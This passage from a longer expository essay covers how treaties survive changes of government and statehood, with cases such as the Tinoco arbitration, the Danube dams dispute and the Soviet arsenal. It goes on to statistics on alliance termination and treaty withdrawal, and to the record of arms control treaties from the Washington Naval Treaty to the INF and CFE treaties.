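Comparisons within one country are somewhat safer. Zimbabwe's farmers and the people of Matabeleland lived under the same constitution and the same government, so neither the wording nor the ruler can explain why only the farmers were protected. But the reasoning is circular if a group is called powerful because its rights survived, so the test is whether an observer could have identified the strong defenders beforehand. An observer in Zimbabwe in 1980 could have identified the farmers from the export figures. A careful observer in Germany in 1932 would have named the trade unions, which had millions of members, and the Catholic Centre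 Party, but both were gone by the summer of 1933.

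## What happens to treaties when governments and states change

A country's treaties remain in force even when a revolution legally ends its constitution. Under international law, the party to a treaty is the state, which continues to exist when rebels take over its government. However a new government came to power, it is therefore bound by the treaties its predecessors left in force, including any it fought those predecessors over.

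### A usurper's contracts

The case lawyers usually cite for this rule concerned banknotes and an oil concession, not a treaty. In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the army to overthrow the president. He won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, introduced a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe. The restored government then cancelled his contracts and his high-denomination banknotes. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in those notes, and of a British-owned company whose oil concession covered half the country.

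The two governments chose William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator. His award appears in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had taken power in breach of the 1871 constitution, so his acts could not bind the country. Taft answered that revolutions by their nature break the old constitution, so on Costa Rica's argument no revolution could ever produce a government. He asked only whether Tinoco had actually controlled the country, and found that he had, for two years without serious resistance. He also ruled that Britain's refusal to recognise Tinoco did not defeat its claim.

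Taft quoted the jurist John Bassett Moore for the general principle that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". He also quoted Edwin Borchard, another American authority, who applied the principle to treaties made by a government that had seized power.

Taft accepted Britain's principle but denied it most of the money. He refused to make Costa Rica repay $200,000 that the bank had paid out, because the bank must have known the money would support Tinoco and his brother abroad. He gave the bank only a $100,000 mortgage that the state had obtained from the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because it included tax exemptions, which only the full congress could grant under Tinoco's own constitution, and a single chamber had approved it. A new government is therefore bound by its predecessor's valid promises, but it has a good deal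 of room to dispute whether a promise was valid.

### The tsar's debts

Russia, a much larger country, had already defied the principle by the time Taft wrote. In February 1918 the Bolshevik government cancelled all of Russia's foreign loans. Over a million French savers held Russian bonds, and the British and French governments had lent heavily during the war. Most of the bonds were contracts with private investors, so this case too tests continuity between governments more than treaty law.

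The creditors never accepted the cancellation, but they had no way to collect. At the 1922 Genoa conference, Soviet delegates offered to discuss the pre-war debts if Western governments provided new credit and paid for the damage their troops had done in the Russian civil war, but the talks failed.

Britain and the Soviet Union settled in 1986 by giving up their claims against each other. Britain then paid its claimants out of Russian money held in London since the revolution. Russia agreed in 1996 and 1997 to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what the bondholders claimed. It reached the outline of that deal in the same month that it sold its first international bonds since the revolution, and the two events were probably connected.

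The legal claim lasted longer than the Soviet Union, but almost all of the original lenders died without being repaid. The claim still had some value because a government that wanted to borrow again had a reason to settle it, but this gave little protection to someone who had put their savings into Russian railways in 1905.

### The plea that circumstances have changed

New rulers still owe the good-faith performance that Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires, and those who want a lawful way out often look to Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. A party can use it to end a treaty only if all of these conditions hold:

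- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms what they still have to do.
- The party making the plea did not bring about the change by its own breach.
- The treaty does not establish a boundary.

Suppose two kingdoms agree that the first may use the second's port for fifty years at a fixed rent, and then a revolution turns the first into a republic. The republic cannot escape the treaty by arguing that its government has changed, because it needs the port for the same reasons the king did and owes the same rent. It would have a much better argument if the two kings had promised to defend each other's thrones, since the purpose of that treaty was to protect the monarchies.

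A shift in power is an even weaker basis for pleading that circumstances have changed. A state that has become much stronger can break its promises with fewer consequences, but its obligations are no heavier than before. The plea is also harder to use when the parties expected an upheaval and discussed it in the treaty, since they can hardly claim later that they did not foresee it.

The International Court of Justice has rarely considered the argument that a fundamental change of circumstances releases a state from a treaty, and has never accepted it. In 1973 it rejected Iceland's claim that changes in fishing had released the country from an agreement to let the Court settle fishing disputes with Britain. In a rare success for this argument, the European Court of Justice in 1998 upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia, which had collapsed into war.

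Losing the legal argument may do a government little harm, though. Iceland ignored the Court, sent its coastguard to cut British trawlers' nets, and by 1976 had got Britain to accept a 200-mile fishing zone. Governments also have easier ways out of a treaty than Article 62, such as using an exit clause, renegotiating, or quietly no longer complying.

### When the state itself changes

The principle that a state remains bound by its treaties does not determine whether they still apply when a colony becomes independent or a federation breaks up, because a different state now governs the territory. The 1978 United Nations convention on state succession has separate rules for different kinds of change, and states have followed them unevenly.

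| Change | Rule in the convention | An example from practice |
|---|---|---|
| A colony becomes independent | It starts with a clean slate. It may join the old ruler's multilateral treaties by giving notice, but a bilateral treaty continues only if both sides agree | Tanganyika offered in 1961 to keep applying Britain's bilateral treaties for two years while it decided which ones it wanted |
| A state breaks up, or part of it leaves | Treaties that covered the whole territory bind each successor | The Czech Republic and Slovakia both accepted Czechoslovakia's multilateral treaties |
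| Two states unite | Each one's treaties continue in the territory they covered | Germany consulted East Germany's treaty partners after 1990 and let most of the treaties lapse |

The argument for the clean slate is that a colony had no say in the treaties its ruler made for it. This is a good argument, but it also applies to some other new states. Although Ukraine had a seat at the United Nations in Soviet times, it had very little influence over Soviet foreign policy. Yet the convention classes it as part of a state that broke up, so it does not get a clean slate.

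Few governments have committed themselves to these rules. The United Nations convention took eighteen years to enter into force and had only 23 parties in August 2026. Eleven of those emerged from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council has joined. Most colonies were already independent by 1978, and the convention does not apply to earlier successions unless states agree otherwise, so the clean-slate rule came too late for most of the countries it would have helped. Large states that did not expect to break up also had little reason to sign.

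Boundaries are an exception to the clean slate rule. A new state takes over its predecessor's treaty boundaries even without consenting to them, along with some other rights attached to particular land or water. Libya and Chad fought for years over the Aouzou Strip, a piece of desert along their border. France, which then ruled Chad, had agreed on the boundary with Libya's king in a 1955 treaty that either side could end after twenty years. By the time the dispute reached the International Court of Justice, Chad was independent and Muammar Gaddafi had overthrown the king. The Court held in 1994 that the boundary remained valid even if the treaty had ended, and Libya withdrew its troops within months.

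Libya had already lost most of the war, which must have made it easier to withdraw. But most new governments have practical reasons to leave boundaries alone. In 1964 African leaders pledged to respect the borders they had inherited at independence, although Europeans had drawn many of them with little regard for the people living there. Nearly every government had a border that a neighbour might question, so reopening any border was dangerous for all of them.

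### Hungary, Slovakia and the Danube dams

A dispute over two dams on the Danube involved both a change of regime and the end of a state. In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system, with one dam at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and another downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. Opposition to the project became part of the campaign against communist rule in Hungary, and Hungary stopped work in 1989. In May 1992 its elected government gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia went ahead with its own version and diverted the river in October, then ceased to exist at the end of the year. The Wilson Center's *Solving The Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Dam Conflict* credits intense pressure from the European Union with getting Hungary and Slovakia to agree in April 1993 to go to court.

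Hungary argued that the treaty had been meant to further "socialist integration", which no longer existed, and that both countries had since become market economies. The International Court of Justice (1997) accepted that the politics of 1977 had mattered when the parties made the treaty. But the treaty's aims were to produce electricity, control floods and improve navigation, and the Court did not think political conditions were linked closely enough to those aims to have been an essential basis of consent. Hungary also cited lower expected profits and new environmental knowledge. The Court replied that expected profits had not fallen enough to transform the obligations, that the parties could have foreseen some of the environmental developments, and that the treaty had articles for adapting to them. It added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases.

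The Court also rejected Hungary's argument that a state of necessity had ended the treaty. In its view, necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty, which may then lie dormant, but the duty to perform returns when the emergency ends. Both sides had broken the treaty, Hungary by abandoning its share of the work and Czechoslovakia by diverting the river, but the Court found that these breaches didn't end it. It thought that letting mutual violations end a treaty on which the parties had already spent years and a great deal of money would set a disturbing precedent.

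Hungary's last argument was that the treaty had ended when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist. The Court declined to decide whether the convention's general rule on the breakup of states binds countries that never joined the convention. It relied on the narrower rule about treaties attached to territory, which it considered binding on all states. Because the treaty created rights and duties attached to a stretch of the Danube, Slovakia became a party to it on the day the country became independent.

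The Court told the two countries to negotiate, and to run the system jointly unless they agreed otherwise. According to the Slovak government (2002), negotiators finished a draft agreement on carrying out the judgment in February 1998 and the Slovak cabinet approved it. The new government that Hungary elected that spring would not sign. Slovakia asked the Court for a further judgment the same year. XpatLoop's *Decades-Long Danube Dispute* (2025) reports that by 2017 the two sides had agreed to drop the case with the main issue unresolved.

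Hungary has never built the dam at Nagymaros. In July 2025 its energy minister described a draft deal under which it would formally give up the plan (bne IntelliNews, *Hungary, Slovakia close to deal on Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros HPP*, 2025). Hungary also wanted more water and a third of Gabčíkovo's electricity at favourable prices (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary and Slovakia closer on agreement about regulating water flow*). Slovakia has kept investing in its half, and in August 2026 it signed a contract worth more than €465 million for new turbines. The head of the state company that runs the plant told Teraz.sk that Gabčíkovo cannot reach its full 720 megawatts unless the Hungarian part is completed (*Premiér*, 2026).

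A much more limited agreement has worked better. In 1995 the two governments temporarily agreed that Slovakia would send an average of 400 cubic metres of water a second down the old riverbed. When the Danube ran low in August 2026 and Hungary asked for more, Slovakia refused, but its environment minister described the 400 cubic metres as an international obligation that it was meeting, according to ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026). Slovakia gives up some electricity to supply the water, but that electricity is worth far less than Hungary would have spent on a dam that its voters hated.

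### Who inherited the Soviet arsenal

The breakup of the Soviet Union created a succession problem that nobody wanted to settle through a convention few states had joined. In July 1991 the Soviet Union and the United States had signed START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Five months later the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries. More than 3,000 of the warheads were outside Russia, most of them in Ukraine and Kazakhstan and the rest in Belarus.

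After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States negotiated a new agreement, the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the four republics that had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. All four became parties to START. Russia kept the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear power, and the other three promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. A new agreement was needed because the world might have gained three nuclear powers if all four republics had inherited the Soviet Union's position, and START would not have covered the weapons outside Russia if only Russia had inherited it.

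Ukraine continued to bargain after the protocol. Its parliament approved START in November 1993 with thirteen conditions, including one that Ukraine would give up only 42 percent of the warheads, and it denied that Ukraine had to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promptly. Ukraine's bargaining position was weak because Moscow controlled the launch codes and the warheads would have been expensive to maintain, but it could still hold out for better terms. In 1994 it accepted reactor fuel, financial help and written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. All the warheads had left the three republics by the end of 1996, and the parties had made the cuts that START required by December 2001.

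Judged by whether the parties carried out their obligations, this is the most successful of the cases here, and the general law of succession contributed little to it. The parties wrote down who owed what, compensated the state that was giving up most, and had inspectors who could check the result. The assurances Ukraine received had none of that support, and they are a fairly clear example of the commitment problem: once the warheads were gone, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

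### A treaty of friendship between enemies

Iran and the United States promised each other "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" in the Treaty of Amity of 1955. The shah's government signed it two years after a coup that the United States and Britain helped organise, so the revolutionaries of 1979 had good reason to disown it. Either side could end the treaty with a year's notice, but neither did for almost forty years after the revolution.

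The United States was the first to invoke its 1955 Treaty of Amity with Iran. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, it sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, partly under the treaty, which let either country take disputes there. The Court ruled in 1980 that the treaty still applied, even though the United States had since broken off diplomatic relations. Iran refused to take part in the case and did not release the hostages until January 1981, after a separate deal over Iran's frozen assets.

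Iran also sued the United States under the treaty three times. The first case, filed in 1992 over American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, failed in 2003. The second, filed in 2016, concerned the seizure of Iranian assets. In 2023 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the largest claim, but that the United States had violated parts of the treaty and owed compensation. Iran filed the third case in 2018 over renewed sanctions. That October the Court ordered the United States to exempt certain humanitarian goods and aircraft safety parts from the sanctions, and the United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

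The United States banned nearly all trade with Iran during most of those years, even though the treaty was meant to encourage it. A count of treaties in force would include the Treaty of Amity from 1957, when it took effect, until 2019, when the American notice of termination ran out. The two governments had stopped keeping its promises of friendship and commerce by about 1980, but the clause about the Court stayed in use because each government in turn wanted to rely on it.

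A government can also reject a treaty and still act much as if it were bound by it. After 1949, the Chinese Communists said that the treaties that gave Britain Hong Kong, including the lease on most of the territory, were unequal and had no force. But they left Britain there until the lease ran out in 1997, because the colony brought in foreign currency and gave China a way to trade with the West.

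### Which treaties new rulers keep

Lawyers and historians studied the cases above because something went wrong, so these cases make new regimes look more defiant than they usually are. Thousands of agreements on mail, aviation and extradition pass from one government to the next without anyone writing about them. Even revolutionary governments tend to choose which inherited treaties to keep instead of rejecting them all.

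The Bolsheviks disowned the tsar's secret treaties and debts, but in June 1918 they announced that they would observe the Geneva conventions on the treatment of wounded soldiers. In 1979, Iran's revolutionaries left a Western-backed alliance, cancelled a defence agreement with the United States, and disowned two articles of a 1921 treaty that Moscow could use to justify sending in troops, but they stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promises that both regimes dropped had given foreign armies or creditors power over the country, while those they kept required little of them at the time or gave them something they wanted.

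A treaty can also survive because leaving would be too expensive. Many Egyptians disliked the 1979 peace with Israel, and the Muslim Brotherhood had opposed it from the start. Yet the generals who took over when Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011 promised within a day to honour Egypt's treaties. The Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi kept the peace as president, and so did the officers who overthrew him in 2013. Leaving would have put about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid at risk, and a war with Israel would have cost far more.

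New regimes often need money and recognition, and foreign governments can withhold both until the new regime affirms its country's existing treaties. A regime that was already rich and secure when it took power would have less reason to honor them. So would a government that stays in office while its country becomes much stronger, and Article 62 doesn't protect its weaker treaty partners if it simply refuses to comply.

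A new government sometimes has little power to end a treaty it opposes. Cuba leased Guantánamo Bay to the United States in 1903, and under a 1934 treaty the lease continues until both countries agree to end it or the Americans leave. Fidel Castro's government cashed one rent cheque in 1959, but Cuba has treated the lease as illegitimate ever since. The United States kept sending annual cheques of about $4,000 for decades, and it still has the base.

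## Statistics on how alliances and treaties end

Military alliances are a better source of averages than famous disputes because researchers have compiled a dataset of the alliances states have signed since 1815, including those whose end drew little attention.

### How 304 alliances ended

Leeds and Savun's *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), a draft of their 2007 article *Terminating Alliances*, tracks 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Each alliance promised military help, neutrality or at least consultation in a crisis. The study excludes pacts that promised only not to attack.

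| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 |
| An outside power ended a member's independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| A member broke a major promise or left early | 105 | 8.8 |
| The members agreed on different main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| Still in force at the end of 2001, or renewed with the same main obligations | 44 | not calculated |

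About a third of the alliances ended in violation. The alliances that ran their full course were on average the shortest, so an alliance's length is a bad guide to its reliability.

These figures mostly measure whether an alliance was legally in force, rather than whether its members obeyed it. If both governments said that an alliance continued, Leeds and Savun counted it as still in force, even when one of them seemed to have violated it. Obedience is easier to judge when war breaks out and an ally has to either fight or stay out. In those cases, allies have broken their promises about a quarter of the time.

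### A shift in power compared with a change of rulers

An alliance can end in several ways, and each may have different causes, so Leeds and Savun used a competing-risks model, which estimates a separate hazard rate for each kind of ending. When they estimated the hazard of violation, for example, an alliance that ended through conquest dropped out of the data in that year. They also compared conditions in each year with those at signing, whereas earlier studies had looked only at changes within five-year periods.

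The table gives the estimated increase in the yearly hazard after each kind of change. "Early ending" covers both violation and renegotiation. The figures for violation alone are the draft's coefficients converted into percentages.

| Change affecting either member | Early ending | Violation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of world power has moved by more than 10 percent since signing | +88% | +154% |
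| Its political institutions have changed since signing | +53% | +76% |
| The outside threat to it has fallen by more than 30 percent since signing | +62% | +37%, not statistically significant |
| It forms a new alliance with another state that year | +226% | +119% |

Suppose an alliance normally has a 6 percent chance of ending early in any year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 54 percent. The higher risk after a change in institutions lowers that chance to about 38 percent, and the higher risk after a change in power lowers it to about 30 percent.

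A power shift looks somewhat more dangerous to an alliance than a change of institutions, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which is worse. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in the risk of early ending is 18 to nearly 200 percent for a power shift and 6 to 123 percent for a change of institutions. Leeds and Savun did not assume that a revolution ends a country's alliances, so the result for institutions does not simply follow from how they coded the data. They recorded an ending only if the new government said the alliance was over, as the Bolsheviks did in 1917. They doubt their largest figure, which is for new alliances, because a government that already wants to leave an old ally has a reason to look for a new one.

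The power shifts in this study were also small. A state that went from 5 percent of the world's military and industrial capabilities to 5.6 percent would count, as would one that declined by the same amount. Setting the cut-off for a change in power anywhere from 5 to 30 percent led to the same conclusion. We can learn little from this about a country that becomes several times stronger than its partners. Leeds and Savun also did not try to determine which member was responsible for an ending, since each has an incentive to blame the other, so their results can't show whether rising or declining states are more likely to break a deal.

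Alliances between a major and a minor power were 59 percent less likely to end in violation than alliances between states of similar rank, perhaps because the stronger state gets something other than military help in return for its protection. Inequality by itself therefore does not seem to make violation more likely, which fits the theory that a deal fails when the balance of power shifts after the parties set its terms. But allies usually share an enemy, and an ally that becomes stronger may leave simply because it no longer needs help. When a treaty restrains its own members, a member that becomes stronger has a different motive, which is to take what the treaty forbids.

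The theory also suggested that a stronger party would often get new terms without openly breaking the old ones, but the evidence for this is weak. A change in power raised the estimated hazard of renegotiation by about 30 percent, but the result is compatible with anything from a moderate fall to more than a doubling.

Most changes of government leave a country's institutions intact. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examined these changes using bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001. Nondemocracies were more likely to end an alliance early when a new leader depended on different domestic groups from the previous one, as when a party backed by unions replaces a party backed by landowners. The study found no such effect in democracies.

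Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found broadly the same difference in United Nations votes and economic sanctions. In trade, however, a change in leaders' supporters led to policy changes in democracies too. They attribute the difference to elections and policymaking rules, which give a democratic leader less reason and less opportunity to reverse course.

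A shift in power therefore looks like a bigger danger to a democracy's allies than an election, while an autocracy's allies have to worry about both. This comparison is rough because it combines studies with different periods and models, and it assumes the country stays a democracy.

### Terms that help a promise last

Having a democratic member was associated with a 55 percent lower hazard of an alliance being violated, and promising cooperation on non-military matters, such as trade, with a 62 percent lower hazard. A government that violates an alliance that includes trade cooperation may lose the trade as well as the ally.

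Formal ratification had no detectable effect on whether alliances were violated, although it appeared to make renegotiation less likely. The estimate for violations is imprecise, and ratification could still have cut them by half. Alliances that required members to coordinate forces in peacetime were violated more often, which Leeds and Savun had not expected. They suggest that ambitious plans sometimes collapse early, as a military union between Syria and Libya did soon after 1980.

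Seventy percent of the alliances had a specified duration or stated conditions for ending them. An expiry clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it, while an escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains both as responses to uncertainty. Governments that don't know what an agreement will be worth later may sign only if they can revisit it. Leeds and Savun's results partly support her. Specifying a duration raised the hazard of renegotiation by 168 percent and had no clear effect on violation.

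Exit clauses involve a similar trade-off. An easy exit encourages governments to join and to promise more, but discourages their partners from spending money in reliance on the treaty. Most exit clauses require a government to give notice but not reasons, with arms control treaties as the main exception. Weak states have good reason to want an exit clause in organisations where they can be outvoted, and international organisations created since 1945 are more likely to have one if they decide by majority or weighted vote than if they need unanimity.

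Ceasefires are a harder test of written terms, because the parties have just been at war. Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) found that peace after wars between states lasted longer under stronger agreements, especially those with demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. The analysis controlled for how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and how strong each side was. These provisions make a surprise attack harder and help both sides keep an accidental clash from escalating.

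Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen challenged this in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005). They found that ceasefires were more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the two sides into stopping. They also found some evidence that strong terms did not make up for this pressure. Their results and the finding they challenged may both be right. A buffer zone can prevent a war that neither side wants, but it is much less useful against a government that thinks it would now win.

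### How often states withdraw

Governments rarely withdraw from multilateral treaties. Between 1945 and 2004 they ratified treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and withdrew 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after the Second World War, only 191 had lost a member this way. Another count, which runs to 2010 and includes only unilateral exits, lists 572 exits and 74,255 ratifications, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. The two counts cover different sets of treaties, and different definitions of withdrawal probably explain much of the gap. For instance, ratifying a revised treaty can automatically end a state's membership of the old version without the state breaking a promise.

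Older treaties are more likely to have lost members. Of the 265 treaties concluded in the first five years after the war, 14 percent had lost members by 2004. Because these treaties had the most time to lose members, the figure does not show that the risk in any given year rises as a treaty ages.

A government determined to leave a treaty can do so even if the treaty doesn't allow it. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although neither organisation's rules provided for withdrawal. They all later came back, and everyone involved agreed to treat the absence as a pause in participation. Some of the returning states paid part of the dues they had missed.

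Many exits from international organisations are temporary. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 exits since 1914, a little over four a year. They say that leaving has significant drawbacks, but that governments often do it to press for institutional change. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they doubted that departures generally kill an organisation. Governments were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when other members had already left. Nationalism was not the main driver of withdrawals between 1945 and the late 2010s.

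The past two years have been unusual for withdrawals from international organizations and treaties. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025. The United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 more international organizations and treaties, including the United Nations' framework convention on climate change. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. It left UNESCO twice before, in 1984 and 2018, and returned both times.

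The West African exits fit the pattern that Leeds and colleagues found, since the coups brought in rulers with different supporters, but the American exits do not. The United States left the Paris agreement in 2020 under Trump, rejoined in 2021 under Joe Biden and left again under Trump, and American power did not shift enough to explain these reversals. One country is not enough to overturn an average, but the United States is party to a great many treaties. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, which announced the 2022 study, Leeds said that Brexit and the changes of Trump's first term might be exceptions to democratic consistency, and that polarisation could alter the pattern.

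### Why low exit rates prove little

If governments mostly promise what they already intend to do, few will want to leave their treaties. Some people argue that international institutions merely screen out the states least likely to comply (the political science blog Duck of Minerva, 2013).

Suppose 100 states consider a treaty against a weapon, and 80 of them do not want to build it. If only those 80 sign, every member complies and none leaves, but the treaty has changed nothing. Now suppose all 100 sign, and 15 of the 20 that want the weapon give it up because of the treaty, while the other five cheat. Compliance is only 95 percent, but the treaty has restrained 15 governments.

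Such screening may partly explain the better record of democracies. Democracies that ally with each other are more likely to promise only consultation, and their defence pacts more often limit the circumstances in which they must fight, so they have fewer promises to break. They may be cautious because they expect to be held to their word. If so, the law does constrain them, but much of its effect occurs before they sign.

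Exit rates also exclude governments that stop complying without leaving, as Iran and the United States did with their treaty of friendship. Formal withdrawal can even show some respect for the law, since a state that didn't care could ignore its obligations without giving notice.

Leeds and Savun partly address the selection problem by following alliances after the conditions that led to them have changed. Even then, they found fewer violations where governments had more to lose by breaking the alliance. But they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an alliance's terms from the effect of the circumstances that led governments to choose them. States with good relations may be more likely to add a trade agreement to an alliance, and might have kept the alliance without one.

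## The record of arms control treaties as power shifts

Arms control treaties limit or ban their members' weapons, so they test more directly than alliances whether a promise survives when a member grows stronger. Most of the treaties that capped the forces of great powers have ended. The usual explanations are that the balance of power between the members changed, a country outside the treaty grew stronger, new technology undermined the limits, or cheating or domestic politics destroyed support for the treaty. More than one can apply to the same treaty, and a government's public reason may not be its main one.

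### Why governments make so few of these treaties

Two rivals that arm against each other could reach the same settlement without paying for the weapons, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. Full inspections could remove that fear, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

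In their model, country A wants to stop country B from arming. In an invented example that leaves out the discount on later years, a deal would save the two countries 8 units they would otherwise waste on weapons or war. If B cheats, it spends 1 and has a 20 percent chance of getting the weapon that year, and having the weapon is worth 30 more to B than the punishment for cheating. Cheating is therefore worth 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5. A can offer B at most all 8 units for complying, which B loses if it gets the weapon or if A catches it trying. If A catches a failed attempt with probability *t*, B complies only if 8 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) is at least 5, so *t* must be at least 0.53.

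Suppose that satellites and spies give A a *t* of only 0.4, and that inspectors would raise it to 0.7. B could still expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth 5 more to B than having no deal. A deal must therefore leave B at least 5 of the 8 units and A at most 3. If what the inspectors learned would make attacking B worth 2 more to A, a deal is still possible. If it would make attacking worth 4 more, A would do better to attack, so B keeps the inspectors out and there is no deal. If inspections did not make attacking more valuable to A, the two countries could always find a deal, however quickly B could arm.

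Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the offices of the service that guarded him, since either could have hidden weapons work. The CIA had agents on some inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at these sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

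The theory also explains which weapons the superpowers limited. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos from above. Intermediate-range missiles moved on trucks, so limiting them required inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, which included using a sensor at a factory gate to identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

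Coe and Vaynman's model explains why governments enter a treaty better than it explains why they later leave. In the model, the balance of power shifts only because country B arms, which leaves out the possibility that a third country grows stronger. Most of the treaty collapses below involve something the model omits.

### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors were unnecessary, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch.

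Japan's limit was 60 percent of America's, but Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent. They assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be 50 percent larger than the defender's, and a 70 percent limit would have left the American fleet just short of that margin. Japan accepted 60 percent partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific.

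Many Japanese naval officers never forgave the politicians who had agreed to these limits. In 1930 the prime minister overruled the naval staff to sign the London treaty. An ultranationalist shot him a few months later, and he died the next year. By 1934 the navy had forced out the leading admirals who supported the limits. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to withdraw from the Washington treaty. In January 1936 it left the talks on a new treaty when the other powers refused it an equal fleet, and by the end of that year no treaty limited its navy.

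Japan said it left the treaty because the ratio was humiliating and because longer-range ships and aircraft had made 60 percent too little to defend the country. Its relative strength does not explain the decision well. Japan had built nearly up to its limits while the United States had stayed well below its own, but the American economy was still about five times as large. Congress voted in 1934 to build up to the treaty limits and in 1940 to expand the navy by another 70 percent, and Japan could not keep up. A government thinking only about the balance of ships might have kept the treaty, which held back the richer country more. The change in who controlled Japanese policy seems more important.

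### Four treaties from the Cold War and its end

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that if one side could shoot missiles down, the other would build more. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site each. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted disarmament, stability and advantage from the treaty all at once.

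President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which ended on 13 June 2002. He said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea, which had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. Interceptor technology had also improved. But the United States could leave at little risk mainly because Russia could do little in response. The Russian economy was about a third smaller than in 1990, and Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake that did not threaten his country. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated land-based long-range missiles with several warheads, though Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) points out that the two countries had never put it into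 practice.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and the treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials dated the first tests to about 2008. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

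The United States officially left the INF Treaty because Russia was cheating, and the evidence persuaded America's allies. It also left because of China, which had never joined the treaty. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty's limits. The United States tested a formerly banned missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, and in 2024 it sent launchers for such missiles to the Philippines, within range of China. Putin had complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were free to build weapons that Russia could not.

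The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, set equal limits for the two blocs, including 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft each. The treaty's parties destroyed more than 50,000 weapons under it. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year, and several of its members later joined NATO, so equality between blocs no longer made sense. The parties agreed in 1999 to replace the bloc limits with national ones, but NATO governments would not ratify the change until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it in response.

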